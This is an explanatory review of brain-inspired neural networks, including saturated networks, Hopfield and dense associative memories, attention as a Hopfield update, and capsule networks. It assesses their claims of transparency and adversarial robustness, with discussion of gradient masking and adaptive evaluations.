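# Brain-inspired neural networks claimed to be more transparent or reliable, and how the claims held up

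## What was promised, and how such promises are tested

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit adds up weighted signals from other units and passes on a result. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. The units are loosely modeled on nerve cells, but the networks now in common use are designed more to train well on available hardware than to imitate biology.

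Since the 1980s, some researchers have looked to the brain for more ideas. They have built memories that recover a whole pattern from a fragment, groups of neurons that stand for an object and its position (capsules), neurons that communicate in brief pulses (spikes), and layers that predict one another's activity. Many of these researchers promised that, besides being accurate, their networks would be easier to understand than ordinary ones, harder to fool, or both. Each of these two promises covers several properties, and evidence that a network has one property is often not evidence that it has another.

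### Why a trained network is hard to read

Every number inside a neural network can be inspected, but inspection alone doesn't reveal what the numbers mean. Checking which inputs activate a single neuron sometimes helps, but often the neuron responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls such neurons polysemantic. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions. If five features have to share two neurons, each neuron must take part in several of them. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis because polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

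Researchers have tried to make neural networks understandable in two ways. Post hoc interpretability uses separate tools to try to explain a network already trained for another purpose. Interpretability by design uses an architecture or training method that makes the network's computation understandable without such tools. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim of this second approach as models in which the explanation is "inseparable from the computation itself".

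Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a network misclassify it while a person notices nothing. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that human vision is "virtually unaffected" by such images. This suggests that brains have some protection that the networks lack, and that imitating the brain could make networks more reliable. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020) also reports a correlation. Image networks with a layer closer to the primate primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, tended to resist such changes better.

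The argument is much weaker for transparency, because nobody can understand a brain by inspecting it either. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) went through several forms of transparency and remarked that humans exhibit none of them. Brain-inspired designs can borrow the idea of giving particular jobs to particular parts. If such a network turns out to be readable, it is probably because of that structure rather than its resemblance to a brain.

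### Three meanings of transparency

Lipton complained that papers claimed interpretability without defining it, and proposed judging it separately for the whole model, its parts and its training algorithm. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by those levels. It is more natural to group the claims for brain-inspired networks by what a reader is supposed to get from the model.

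Some designs assign a meaning to parts of the network in advance. A standard example from outside neuroscience is the concept bottleneck model, which must first predict a list of named concepts (wing colour, beak shape) and only then the species of bird. After training, however, a part may not represent what its label says. Barez and colleagues note that later versions of the bottleneck recover accuracy by letting extra information through, but some of that information is uninterpretable. A fair test is therefore to change one property of the input, such as the tilt of a digit, and check that the part assigned to tilt responds and the others do not. The next step is to set that part by hand and check that the output changes accordingly.

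Other designs offer a computation that a person can follow. In the strict version, which Lipton calls simulatability, a person could work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. A model's size matters more than its type by this standard, so a deep enough decision tree is less transparent than a compact neural network.

A looser version relies on an energy function, a rule that gives every state of a network one number, which is lower when the units' values fit together better. Suppose two units can each be +1 or −1, and the energy is minus their product, so it is −1 when they agree and +1 when they disagree. A network that flips a unit whenever the flip lowers the energy will end with the units in agreement, and anyone can say what it is doing without knowing what either unit stands for. This explains less in a large trained network, because training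 has shaped the energy function through a great many weights, and knowing that the network lowers its energy does not explain why particular states have low energy. Barez and colleagues give a usable measure of followability, which is how much more often people correctly predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with the explanation than without it.

The most demanding meaning is that an explanation matches what causes the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call such an explanation faithful and distinguish it from one that is merely plausible, meaning convincing to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would perform better with these highlights because they could tell which answers to trust, but the highlights wouldn't show how the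 system reached its answers. Better user performance therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. The paper also states that "inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise," so a designer's assurance isn't proof either.

Proof has to come from intervention. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this checkable with two conditions. The importance scores in an explanation must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and the interventions must produce states that the training covered. The simplest intervention is an ablation, which removes or replaces one component to see whether the result depended on it. Barez and colleagues turn this into two ratios:

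- necessity = 1 − (performance without the component ÷ performance of the intact model)
- sufficiency = performance with only that component active ÷ performance of the intact model

If removing a component cuts accuracy from 90 to 30 percent, its necessity is about 0.67. That figure means little unless it is compared with the effect of removing random components of the same size. If removing those cuts accuracy to 35 percent, the original component matters little more than a random one. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask more generally that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, a standard that an attractive picture of a network's internals does not meet.

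### Four meanings of reliability

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. To define "slightly", researchers usually limit either the largest change to any one pixel or the overall size of the change, and write the limit as ε. Adversarial robustness is the accuracy a model keeps when its inputs are changed in this way, up to a stated ε. A robustness figure is close to meaningless without its ε.

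A network that resists tiny adversarial pixel changes may still fail to recognize an object from a new viewpoint, because a chair seen from above differs from the side view in almost every pixel. A test of viewpoint robustness should exclude some angles from training and use them only for measurement.

Out-of-distribution detection is the ability to recognise that an input differs in kind from the training data. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits should flag a photograph of a shoe, because no digit is a correct answer. The common way to inflate a method's results is to tune the detector on the same out-of-distribution images later used to test it, or to test it only on easy ones. For a digit classifier, handwritten letters are a harder and more informative test than random noise.

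A model's confidence is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. Calibration should be tested on fresh data, preferably including some that has drifted from the training set, and reported alongside accuracy. On ten equally common classes, a model that always reports 10 percent confidence can be perfectly calibrated while being no more accurate than random guessing.

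All of these comparisons need a matched baseline, which is an ordinary network of the same size, given the same training and developed with the same care as the new design. Suppose a new network scores 90 percent on rotated digits and an ordinary one scores 80 percent, but only the new one saw rotated digits in training. The ten-point difference may well come from the training data rather than the design.

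Adversarial robustness poses a further problem, because its test is a search. Failure to find an adversarial example can mean that none exists or that the search was poor. Most searches use the gradient, the list of numbers that tells how fast an output changes as each input changes. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the network's error by 0.02, the entry for that pixel is 2. The fast gradient sign method, a cheap attack, computes the gradient of the error once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that makes the error worse:

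x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

where x is the image and L the error. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times.

Gradient-based attacks stall if the gradient is missing or misleading, and a network that looks robust only for that reason shows gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every pixel to black or white. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded image unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but a change that pushes the right pixels over the threshold can still fool the classifier. An adaptive evaluation is a test designed with full knowledge of the defence. Against the rounding defence, an adaptive attacker would run the image through the real rounding step but compute the gradient as if that step were not there.

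### Saturated networks: a defence and a reply in 2017

Nayebi and Ganguli proposed an early brain-inspired defence in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (March 2017). They began from a widely held explanation of adversarial examples, which is that a unit adding up many inputs is vulnerable to many small pushes in the same direction. With 784 pixels and an average weight of 0.1, a push of 0.25 per pixel can move the sum by almost 20. They argued that biological neurons do not add up so many inputs, because their branching input fibres, the dendrites, contain active channels that behave like switches and limit simple summation to roughly ten to a hundred synapses. Much of a dendrite is also either far below or far above its threshold, where a small disturbance makes no difference.

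They did not simulate dendrites. They added a penalty to the training of otherwise ordinary networks that pushed each unit into its saturated range, where its output barely responds to its input:

penalty = λ · Σ φ(h)

The sum runs over all units in all layers, h is a unit's total input, and φ measures how far the unit is from saturation. Some of their networks used the sigmoid σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For these, φ was the sigmoid's slope, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), which is 0.25 at h = 0 and nearly zero when h is far from 0. They raised λ gradually from zero during training. Other networks used the ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In these networks, the penalty pushed inputs below zero.

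The test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and an attack called the fast gradient sign method, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The comparison included ordinary networks and networks given adversarial examples during training (adversarial training). Each cell gives the percentage of digits classified correctly, first without the attack and then under it.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
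|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.6 / 0 | 92.27 / 81.71 | 97.01 / 94.43 |
| ReLU | 98.1 / 0.41 | 92.29 / 91.04 | 95.24 / 94.59 |
| Convolutional | 99.35 / 5.62 | 99.32 / 83.83 | 99.33 / 98.45 |

The saturated networks did best under attack in every comparison, although they had seen no adversarial examples in training. Repeated attacks were little more successful. In one case, Nayebi and Ganguli tried to turn a 3 into a 7 and gave up after 30 million steps. They also found that, along a straight line from one digit to another, a saturated network's output stayed flat for long stretches and then jumped. They thought this flatness was a likely source of the protection.

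Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied on 6 April, in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, with a different interpretation of the same flatness. A flat stretch gives a gradient-based attack no gradient to follow, but it does not put the jump any further away. They trained their own saturated network and examined its gradients. More than 98 percent of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9 percent of the images, every entry was zero, so the attack left the image unchanged.

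The cause was rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. For an input of 20, the sigmoid σ is about 0.999999998, which rounds to 1, so the computed slope σ(1 − σ) is zero. An attacker obtains the gradient by multiplying such slopes through the layers, and the training penalty had reduced them.

To repair the attack, they reduced the steepness of the sigmoids just enough to get usable gradients, used those gradients to build adversarial images, and fed the images to the original, unmodified network. Its accuracy fell from 96.6 percent under the plain attack to 1.7 percent under the repaired one. For a saturated ReLU network, where the saturation was in the final layer, a similar rescaling lowered accuracy from 98.0 to 8.4 percent.

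Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they said they could not be certain the same attack would break the original networks. They also tested only the one-step attack. Even so, their explanation is the better one, because it accounts for the size of the effect and predicts that repairing the gradients alone will restore the attack, as happened. Their criticism does not affect the original paper's calculation for purely linear classifiers. In that calculation, weights with a few very large values, a pattern also found in the brain, raise the change needed to fool the classifier by almost 40 percent relative to the strength of the input, a modest gain compared with the one in the table. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), an early survey, described both the defence and the reply, and noted that a descendant of the Hopfield network relied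 on a similar principle.

The same fault occurs in ordinary networks that nobody has tried to defend against attack, so it is not specific to brain-inspired designs. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers, trained to tell filled from empty bubbles on ballot papers, that were so confident that 32-bit arithmetic again produced gradients of exactly zero. With one standard network, this happened at the first step of the attack for all 1,000 bubble images in the test.

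### From one case to a pattern

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common the problem was. It examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers all claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, but none offered a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) reached similar conclusions at about the same time.

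The gradients failed in different ways. Some defences contained steps with no usable derivative, some added randomness that made any single gradient mostly noise, and some ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. One defence replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros to make the network less linear, which was also Nayebi and Ganguli's goal. When its designers attacked it, the network kept 50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the real encoding but computed the gradient with a smooth approximation, and their attack reduced accuracy to zero. Plain adversarial training, which is not inspired by the brain, kept 47 percent accuracy.

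They also listed five warning signs of masking:

- a one-step attack does better than a repeated one;
- an attack without access to the network's insides does better than one with access;
- an attack with no limit on distortion still fails sometimes;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none;
- a larger ε does not raise the attack's success.

The sign about unlimited distortion applies to the 2017 attack that took 30 million steps. As specified, that attack set no limit on how much the image could change. A picture of a 7 would therefore have been a valid solution, and a search that cannot find one is not working properly.

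Signs of gradient masking are easy to misread. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses a defence with nearly 40 percent accuracy at ε = 0.5, a change large enough to turn any image uniform grey. No real defence could do so well, yet its designers had cited the accuracy curve that included this result as crucial evidence that they were not masking gradients.

Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to conclude that a defence did not obfuscate gradients if it showed none of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that used the list this way, including one on spiking networks. Their counterexample is a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activity and that, according to its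 original evaluation, shows none of the signs. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs at ε = 4/255, an adversarially trained network without the noise kept 50.9 percent accuracy under a ten-step attack, and one noisy version kept 60.6 percent. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy version fell to 44.5 percent, below the network without noise. The same reversal appeared in all sixteen comparisons that Popovic and colleagues made with the ten-step attack.

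The noise-free network in that experiment served as both the ablation, because it lacked only the noise, and the matched baseline, because it had the same architecture and adversarial training. Without it, 44.5 percent would have looked like a respectable score. A fair test of a robustness claim needs at least an ablation, a matched baseline and an attack adapted to the defence. Researchers have been slow to adopt this standard. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector made of spiking neurons, still argues against masking partly on the grounds that one of its signs is absent, and leaves a full adaptive evaluation to future work.

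The attack used to evaluate a defence can itself be tested. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) retrain only the last layer of a defended network. The new layer learns to tell apart two groups of images, one well inside the permitted distance from the original image and one right at the edge. This guarantees that an adversarial example exists within the limit. They then run the attack from the defence's original evaluation. If it misses the guaranteed example, its failure against the real network is no evidence of robustness. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. An attack that passes may still be too weak to break the real network, and the test needs adjusting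 for networks without an ordinary final layer, including some of the more unusual brain-inspired designs. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the robustness literature, still finds no single procedure that deals with gradient masking in every setting.

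## Hopfield networks: from stored memories to attention, 1982 to 2026

An associative memory is a network that recovers a stored pattern from a partial or damaged copy. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities*, described one, loosely based on neurobiology, that "correctly yields an entire memory from any subpart of sufficient size". He also claimed it was reliable in one sense, that the failure of individual components makes little difference to the network as a whole. Others had built associative memories before him. According to Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, his advance was to tie such a memory to an energy function, which makes it possible to prove that recall always ends.

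### How the network recalls a pattern

Each unit i has a state sᵢ, which is either +1 or −1. Every pair of units has a weight wᵢⱼ, which is the same in both directions, and no unit connects to itself. The energy is

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

The ½ is there because the sum counts each pair twice. Two units lower the energy when they agree if the weight between them is positive, and when they differ if it is negative.

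During recall the network updates one unit at a time. It computes the weighted sum of the other units' states, hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ sⱼ, and sets unit i to the sign of that sum. The terms of the energy E that involve unit i add up to −sᵢhᵢ. If sᵢ and hᵢ have the same sign, the unit stays as it is. If their signs differ, the unit flips, which changes −sᵢhᵢ from positive to negative and lowers the energy by 2|hᵢ|. Since each flip lowers the energy and the network has a finite number of states, the flips must stop.

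To store a pattern x, Hopfield's rule sets each weight to wᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ, so that units with equal values in the pattern support each other. To store several patterns, it adds up the weights computed for each one.

Suppose a network has five units, and therefore ten pairs of units, and stores the single pattern (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1). In the stored state, each pair contributes −1 to the energy, for a total of −10. If the first unit is flipped to −1, the four pairs that include it contribute +1 each and the other six still contribute −1 each, so the energy rises to −2. The first unit's input is now +4, because each of the other four units pushes it towards +1. Its next update flips it back, which returns the energy to −10 and restores the memory. The order of updates doesn't matter here, because each of the other units has three units pushing it towards its current state and only one pushing it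 away.

The example network also has a memory that nobody stored, the reversed pattern (−1, +1, −1, −1, +1). Reversing all five units leaves every product sᵢsⱼ unchanged, so this pattern also has an energy of −10. A network that starts with four of its five units wrong will settle there.

### What a reader can and cannot see

This network is transparent in that its designer knows which patterns went in, and anyone can follow the proof that it will settle. Its energy is also easy to interpret. Apart from a constant, it equals minus half the sum of the squared overlaps between the current state and each stored pattern, where the overlap is the number of matching units minus the number of mismatched ones. The weights are harder to interpret because each one adds together contributions from all the patterns, so no single weight can be read as part of one memory.

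The proof also applies only when the weights are symmetric and units update one at a time. If all units update together, the network can alternate between two states forever. Even when the proof applies, it guarantees only that the network will stop changing, and it may stop at the wrong memory.

How often that happens depends on how many patterns the network stores. For random patterns and Hopfield's storage rule, later work in statistical physics put the limit at about 0.138N patterns for a large network of N units. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2024) also reviews a stricter limit, N/(4 ln N), for recall without a single wrong unit. With 1,000 units, the limits are 138 and about 36 patterns. Above roughly 0.05N, the lowest-energy states may no longer be stored patterns, so low energy is not a sign that the answer is right.

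Stable states that nobody stored are called spurious states. In one common kind, each unit takes the value it has in at least two of three stored patterns. In a large network, the energy minimum of such a state is about three quarters as deep as that of a real memory. The number of spurious states grows exponentially as the network stores more patterns. Some can be useful: McAlister and colleagues showed that a network trained on many noisy versions of the same thing can lose the individual versions and settle instead on a prototype that represents them all.

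The final state does not show whether the network has reached a stored pattern, a prototype or an accidental state. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025), in *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*, trained separate classifiers to distinguish the three using each unit's share of the energy, sorted by size. Classifiers trained on ten networks of 256 units worked well on a hundred others. Interpreting even this very simple network takes a post hoc tool, unless the list of stored patterns is available to compare with the final state.

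Hopfield's reliability claim holds up within the same limits. In one of Dehghani's simulations, a network of 400 units stored 18 random patterns and fully recovered one of them after 28 percent of its units had been flipped. Those units were chosen at random, so the recovery doesn't show how the network would cope with an attacker who chose which units to flip.

### Dense associative memory: from features to prototypes

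Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, raised the capacity by changing how the energy depends on the overlaps:

E = −Σ F(xₘ · s), with F(z) = zⁿ

Here xₘ · s is the overlap between the state s and stored pattern m, and the sum runs over all the patterns. With n = 2 this is Hopfield's original network, up to scale and a constant.

A larger n makes the best match count for more. Suppose a network of 100 units is in one of its stored states. Its overlap with that pattern is 100, while its overlap with an unrelated random pattern is typically around 10. With n = 2, the right pattern contributes 10,000 to the sum and an unrelated one contributes about 100, so about a hundred unrelated patterns can match it. With n = 4, the contributions are 100 million and about 10,000, so it takes about ten thousand. In general, capacity grows in proportion to Nⁿ⁻¹.

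Krotov and Hopfield checked this with 2,000 random patterns in a network of 100 units. Their formula for recall without errors gives limits of about 11 patterns for n = 2, 360 for n = 3 and 7,240 for n = 4. As the formula predicts, the networks with n = 2 and n = 3 failed, and the one with n = 4 mostly recovered its patterns perfectly. With n = 5 or more, all 10,000 random starting states ended in a stored pattern. A higher power n makes the network less biologically plausible, because taken literally it requires synapses that join more than two neurons. Krotov and Hopfield later showed that extra neurons with ordinary pairwise connections can produce the same effect.

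They also turned the memory into a classifier of MNIST digits, with 784 units for the pixels and ten for the possible answers. The image fixes the pixel units, and a single update of the answer units completes the pattern. Training adjusts the classifier's 2,000 "memories" from random starting values, as it adjusts the weights of any other network, so they aren't stored images. This one-step version is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary network with one hidden layer, and n = 2 corresponds to the common ReLU unit.

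The memories look different depending on n. With n = 2 or 3 they resemble fragments, and most support three to five different digits. With n = 30 most look like whole digits or large parts of digits, and more than 40 percent support only one answer. For more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, every other memory contributed less than 90 percent as much to the decision as the largest contributor. Krotov and Hopfield describe this as a shift from features to prototypes. Error rates stayed between 1.4 and 1.8 percent across the range.

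This makes the network more transparent. Its answer depends on a sum over the memories, so the largest term is part of the computation rather than an explanation constructed afterwards. For most images, a person can look at the prototype that contributed most of the sum. This is easier when the data are pictures. Krotov and Hopfield note that genomic data, for instance, have no natural arrangement for displaying a prototype.

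### Are prototypes harder to fool?

In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017), Krotov and Hopfield argued that the prototypes also make the network's classifications more like people's. They trained four of these classifiers, with n = 2, 3, 20 and 30, and ran three kinds of test.

For the first, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network classified the image as a particular digit. This produced speckled noise for networks with small n and recognisable digits for those with n = 20 and n = 30. The networks with large n classified the speckled images from the other networks with only about 10 percent confidence, equivalent to guessing among ten digits.

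For the second, they changed a real digit step by step towards the network's second choice and stopped where its top two answers tied. With small n the result looked like the original digit with a little speckle, while with n = 30 it looked like a blend of two digits. The abstract says that such images look ambiguous to human subjects, but the paper supports this with sample pictures and reports no experiment with people.

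The paper's title rests on the third test, in which each network was used to make 10,000 adversarial images, each taken one step beyond the tie, and all four networks then classified them. The network with n = 30 correctly classified 97 percent of the images made on the networks with n = 2 and n = 3. But every network, including the one with n = 30, misclassified about 99 percent of the images made on itself. Krotov and Hopfield point out that the procedure guarantees this, since it keeps changing an image until the network gives the wrong answer.

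The high-order network resists examples transferred from low-order networks but is fooled by examples made on itself. The second result is less damaging if fooling the network takes a visible blend of two digits, since a person might hesitate over such an image too, and the network would then be robust in the sense that matters. But the paper sets no limit on the size of the changes and doesn't report how large they were. It also follows only one path to the tie, and a shorter one may exist. To settle the matter, an attacker would have to search on the n = 30 network itself for the smallest change that fools it, and compare that with the smallest change for n = 2.

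It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from n. In the 2016 experiments, Krotov and Hopfield used a different training objective for large n, which penalized the worst errors much more heavily. They said that this kind of objective pushes the decision boundary away from examples that are only barely correct, which could itself make a network harder to fool. The 2017 paper refers to the same training method and doesn't separate its effect from that of n. It reports that ordinary deep networks with the steeper units resisted attack better than ReLU networks but worse than the dense memories, and concludes that other aspects of the training matter.

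Later papers often repeated the claim without these conditions. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, state that the energy function makes these networks robust against adversarial attacks. Thériault and Tantari (2024), in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*, write that researchers found such networks significantly more explainable and robust than ReLU networks.

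Thériault and Tantari do add a theoretical reason to expect some resistance. In their model, an ordinary Hopfield network generates noisy examples of a hidden pattern, and a dense network uses those examples as its memories to recover the pattern. An attacker starts from the correct pattern and replaces a fraction ε of its units with the matching units of one example. For a dense network with n = 4 and a particular noise level, recovery succeeds as long as ε is below

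ε* = ∛α ÷ (∛α + 1)

where α is six times the number of examples divided by N². At α = 1 the attacker has to replace half the units, and at α = 8 two thirds. Simulations with 1,024 units agreed well with the formula. This explains how more examples can protect a memory, but the attack mixes in one known example instead of searching for the most harmful change. The result doesn't carry over directly to a trained image classifier.

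### A restricted Hopfield network in 2026

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2026) make a newer claim of the same kind in *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks*. A restricted Hopfield network adds hidden layers to the original design. In their version, an encoder compresses a photograph and reduces each number to its sign, the Hopfield layers clean up this code, and a decoder turns it back into an image. The task is to restore memorised photographs, not to classify new ones.

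Under all eight attacks, the new network restored images with less error than a Hopfield network with an exponential energy and a predictive-coding network, whose layers predict one another's activity. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. After a standard repeated gradient attack on networks that had memorised 100 photographs, the mean squared error of the restored images was 0.0064 for the new network, 0.1254 for the exponential one and 0.1302 for the predictive-coding one.

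However, Lin and colleagues computed every attack on a separate surrogate network, an ordinary convolutional autoencoder, and then tested all three memories on the resulting images. They explain that the memories' recurrent structure makes direct gradient attacks less stable. This instability is a reason to suspect gradient masking, particularly because the step that keeps only the signs hides the gradient, just as rounding pixels to black or white does. As in 2017, the evidence comes from transferred examples, not an adaptive attack on the network itself.

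The paper also gives a proof that, with suitable weights, the retrieval step never enlarges a disturbance. The proof does not cover the encoder and its sign step, where a tiny change can turn a −1 into a +1.

An ablation gives firmer evidence that the Hopfield layers help. With 500 memorised photographs and heavy random noise, the full network's error was 0.1133, against 0.3057 without those layers. With 50 photographs, both errors were 0.0002. The ablation tested noise and masked columns, not adversarial images. The main table of attacks covers memories of 50 and 100 photographs, and at those sizes the encoder and decoder alone handled noise almost as well as the full network. Some of the advantage under attack may therefore come from the encoder and decoder rather than the associative memory.

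### From recall to attention

The energy can be made steeper than any power. If F is the exponential function, a network of d two-valued units can store on the order of 2^(d/2) random patterns, although at that limit it loses its ability to correct errors. Ramsauer and colleagues extended this design to states and patterns made of ordinary real numbers. Leaving out constants, their energy is

E(s) = ½ s·s − (1/β) log Σ exp(β xₘ·s)

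The first term keeps the state from growing without limit, and the second favors states similar to the stored patterns. The number β sets how strongly the best match dominates.

The update rule follows from the slope of this energy, which is s − Σ pₘxₘ. The weights pₘ come from the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₘ = exp(β xₘ·s) ÷ Σ exp(β xₗ·s)

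At a resting point the slope is zero, so s must equal Σ pₘxₘ. The update computes that weighted average from the current state and makes it the new state:

s_new = Σ pₘ xₘ

Suppose three stored patterns have scores β xₘ·s of 4, 1 and 0. The new state is about 94 percent the first pattern, 5 percent the second and 2 percent the third. With β four times smaller, the shares are 54, 26 and 20 percent, so the network produces a blend of its memories instead of something close to one of them. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeated updates bring the energy to a stationary value, and that a single update is typically enough when the patterns are well separated.

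Attention is the step in a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, in which each piece of text (a token) gathers information from other tokens. The model computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. For a query q of length d, the output is

attention(q) = Σ pₘ vₘ, where the pₘ are the softmax of q·kₘ/√d

The Hopfield update and attention formulas are identical when the query replaces the state s, the stored patterns xₘ serve as both the keys kₘ and the values vₘ, and β = 1/√d. Ramsauer and colleagues also cover values that are a fixed linear transformation of the keys, in which case attention is a Hopfield update followed by that transformation. In a real transformer, training sets the matrix that produces the values independently of the one that produces the keys. The output is still a softmax lookup in a memory, but Dehghani notes that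 it isn't necessarily a step towards a resting point of the energy.

### Does the match make attention transparent?

Large language models use attention in layer after layer, and researchers still struggle to explain what these models compute. The transparency of Hopfield networks therefore does not carry over to attention, even though attention is a Hopfield update.

A defender can reply that the match applies only to a single layer. A full transformer also has parallel attention heads, feedforward blocks, and connections that carry information past each layer. It passes its input once through a stack of different layers, whereas a Hopfield network repeats one update until it settles. Dehghani likewise holds that attention can be a modern Hopfield update without the whole transformer being the 1982 network.

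The reply is correct and the mathematics still holds, but the inference no longer follows. The argument includes no energy function for the whole trained stack, so it does not guarantee where the stack will settle.

The inference is weak even for a single layer. The designer of a Hopfield network chose the stored patterns and could list them, but in self-attention the "memories" are the tokens of the current text, transformed by learned matrices. The softmax weights show exactly how much each token contributed to the average, but not what the queries, keys and values represent, or what later layers do with the result.

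The match helps more when people know what the memory contains. Ramsauer and colleagues built a layer that can store the training examples and return a weighted average of their labels, and used it to predict properties of drug molecules. It beat the previous best results on two of four datasets. In principle, people can see which known molecules a prediction from such a layer rests on, though any learned encoding applied before the comparison still needs explaining.

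The theory also offers a way to describe trained transformers. A softmax average can be close to one pattern, a blend of a few, or a blend of nearly all of them, and each case corresponds to a different kind of resting point. Ramsauer and colleagues applied this to BERT, an early transformer for text. For each attention head, they counted how many tokens were needed to make up 90 percent of the softmax weight. In the lower layers, many heads averaged over more than half of the tokens. The middle layers often had some heads that averaged over a large share and others that concentrated on at most one token in 32. In the last layers, most heads fell in between. The count measures how widely a head gathers information, but not what that information is.

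*Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (Hoover, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds on a link to statistics. A closely related exponential energy, based on distances, is equivalent to a standard method of estimating a probability distribution from samples. Each stored pattern adds a smooth bump of probability around itself, and lowering the energy means moving to where the total is higher. The paper replaces the smooth bumps with ones that drop to zero at a fixed distance. With a suitable width, the network then recalls every stored pattern exactly, and it can also have additional resting points where the bumps overlap. On image datasets, some of these looked like plausible new pictures. Hoover and colleagues present them as a sign of creativity, and the formula shows how they arise. They are again spurious states, so the list of memories may not include every answer the network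 can give.

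## Capsule networks: the design and its claims, 2011 to 2018

A capsule is a group of neurons whose output is meant to represent one object or part and its pose (its position, orientation and size). Capsules should be more transparent than a Hopfield network, because each one has a specific role and its output values should describe something in the image. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto and Google, developed the idea with colleagues as an alternative to the convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time.

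### The complaint about pooling

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so a filter that responds to a mouth responds to one anywhere in the image. Many of these networks then shrink the grid of responses by max-pooling, which divides it into blocks and keeps only the largest number in each. If a block of four contains 0, 0, 0 and 9, the output is 9 regardless of where the 9 was. The next layer receives evidence of a mouth but not its exact position, and each further round of pooling makes the position less precise.

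In *Transforming Auto-encoders*, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011) argued that convolutional networks were designed for the wrong goal, invariance, meaning activity that stays the same when the object moves. They objected that recognising whose face is in a picture depends on the precise spatial relationship between the nose and the mouth. They wanted only the probability that a part is present to be invariant, and the numbers for its pose to change along with the part, a property called equivariance. In a 2014 Reddit question-and-answer session, Hinton called pooling "a big mistake" and its success a disaster, according to KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014). He also conjectured that capsules might be harder to fool than existing networks.

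Instead of pooling, Hinton and his colleagues proposed recognising an object by checking whether predictions from its parts agree. A mouth has a fixed place in a face, so the mouth's pose can be used to predict the face's pose. The nose gives a second prediction, and if the two match, there is probably a face. When the face tilts, both predictions tilt with it and still match, so the same weights can work for every viewpoint. Repeating this over several levels would parse the image into a tree, with a face as the parent of its mouth and nose. A person could then see which parts the network had assigned to which object.

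The 2011 paper covered only the lowest level of the tree. Its network received an image and the size of a shift, and was trained to produce the shifted image. Each capsule computed a probability and a position (x, y), and the network added the known shift to that position before the capsule generated its part of the image. The result was correct only if x and y tracked the actual position. Hinton and colleagues trained 30 such capsules on handwritten digits and plotted one capsule's x value before and after a three-pixel shift. It changed by the right amount, except near the edge of the capsule's range. This is direct evidence that a number inside the network has its intended meaning, although the network learned that meaning because it was given the shift during training.

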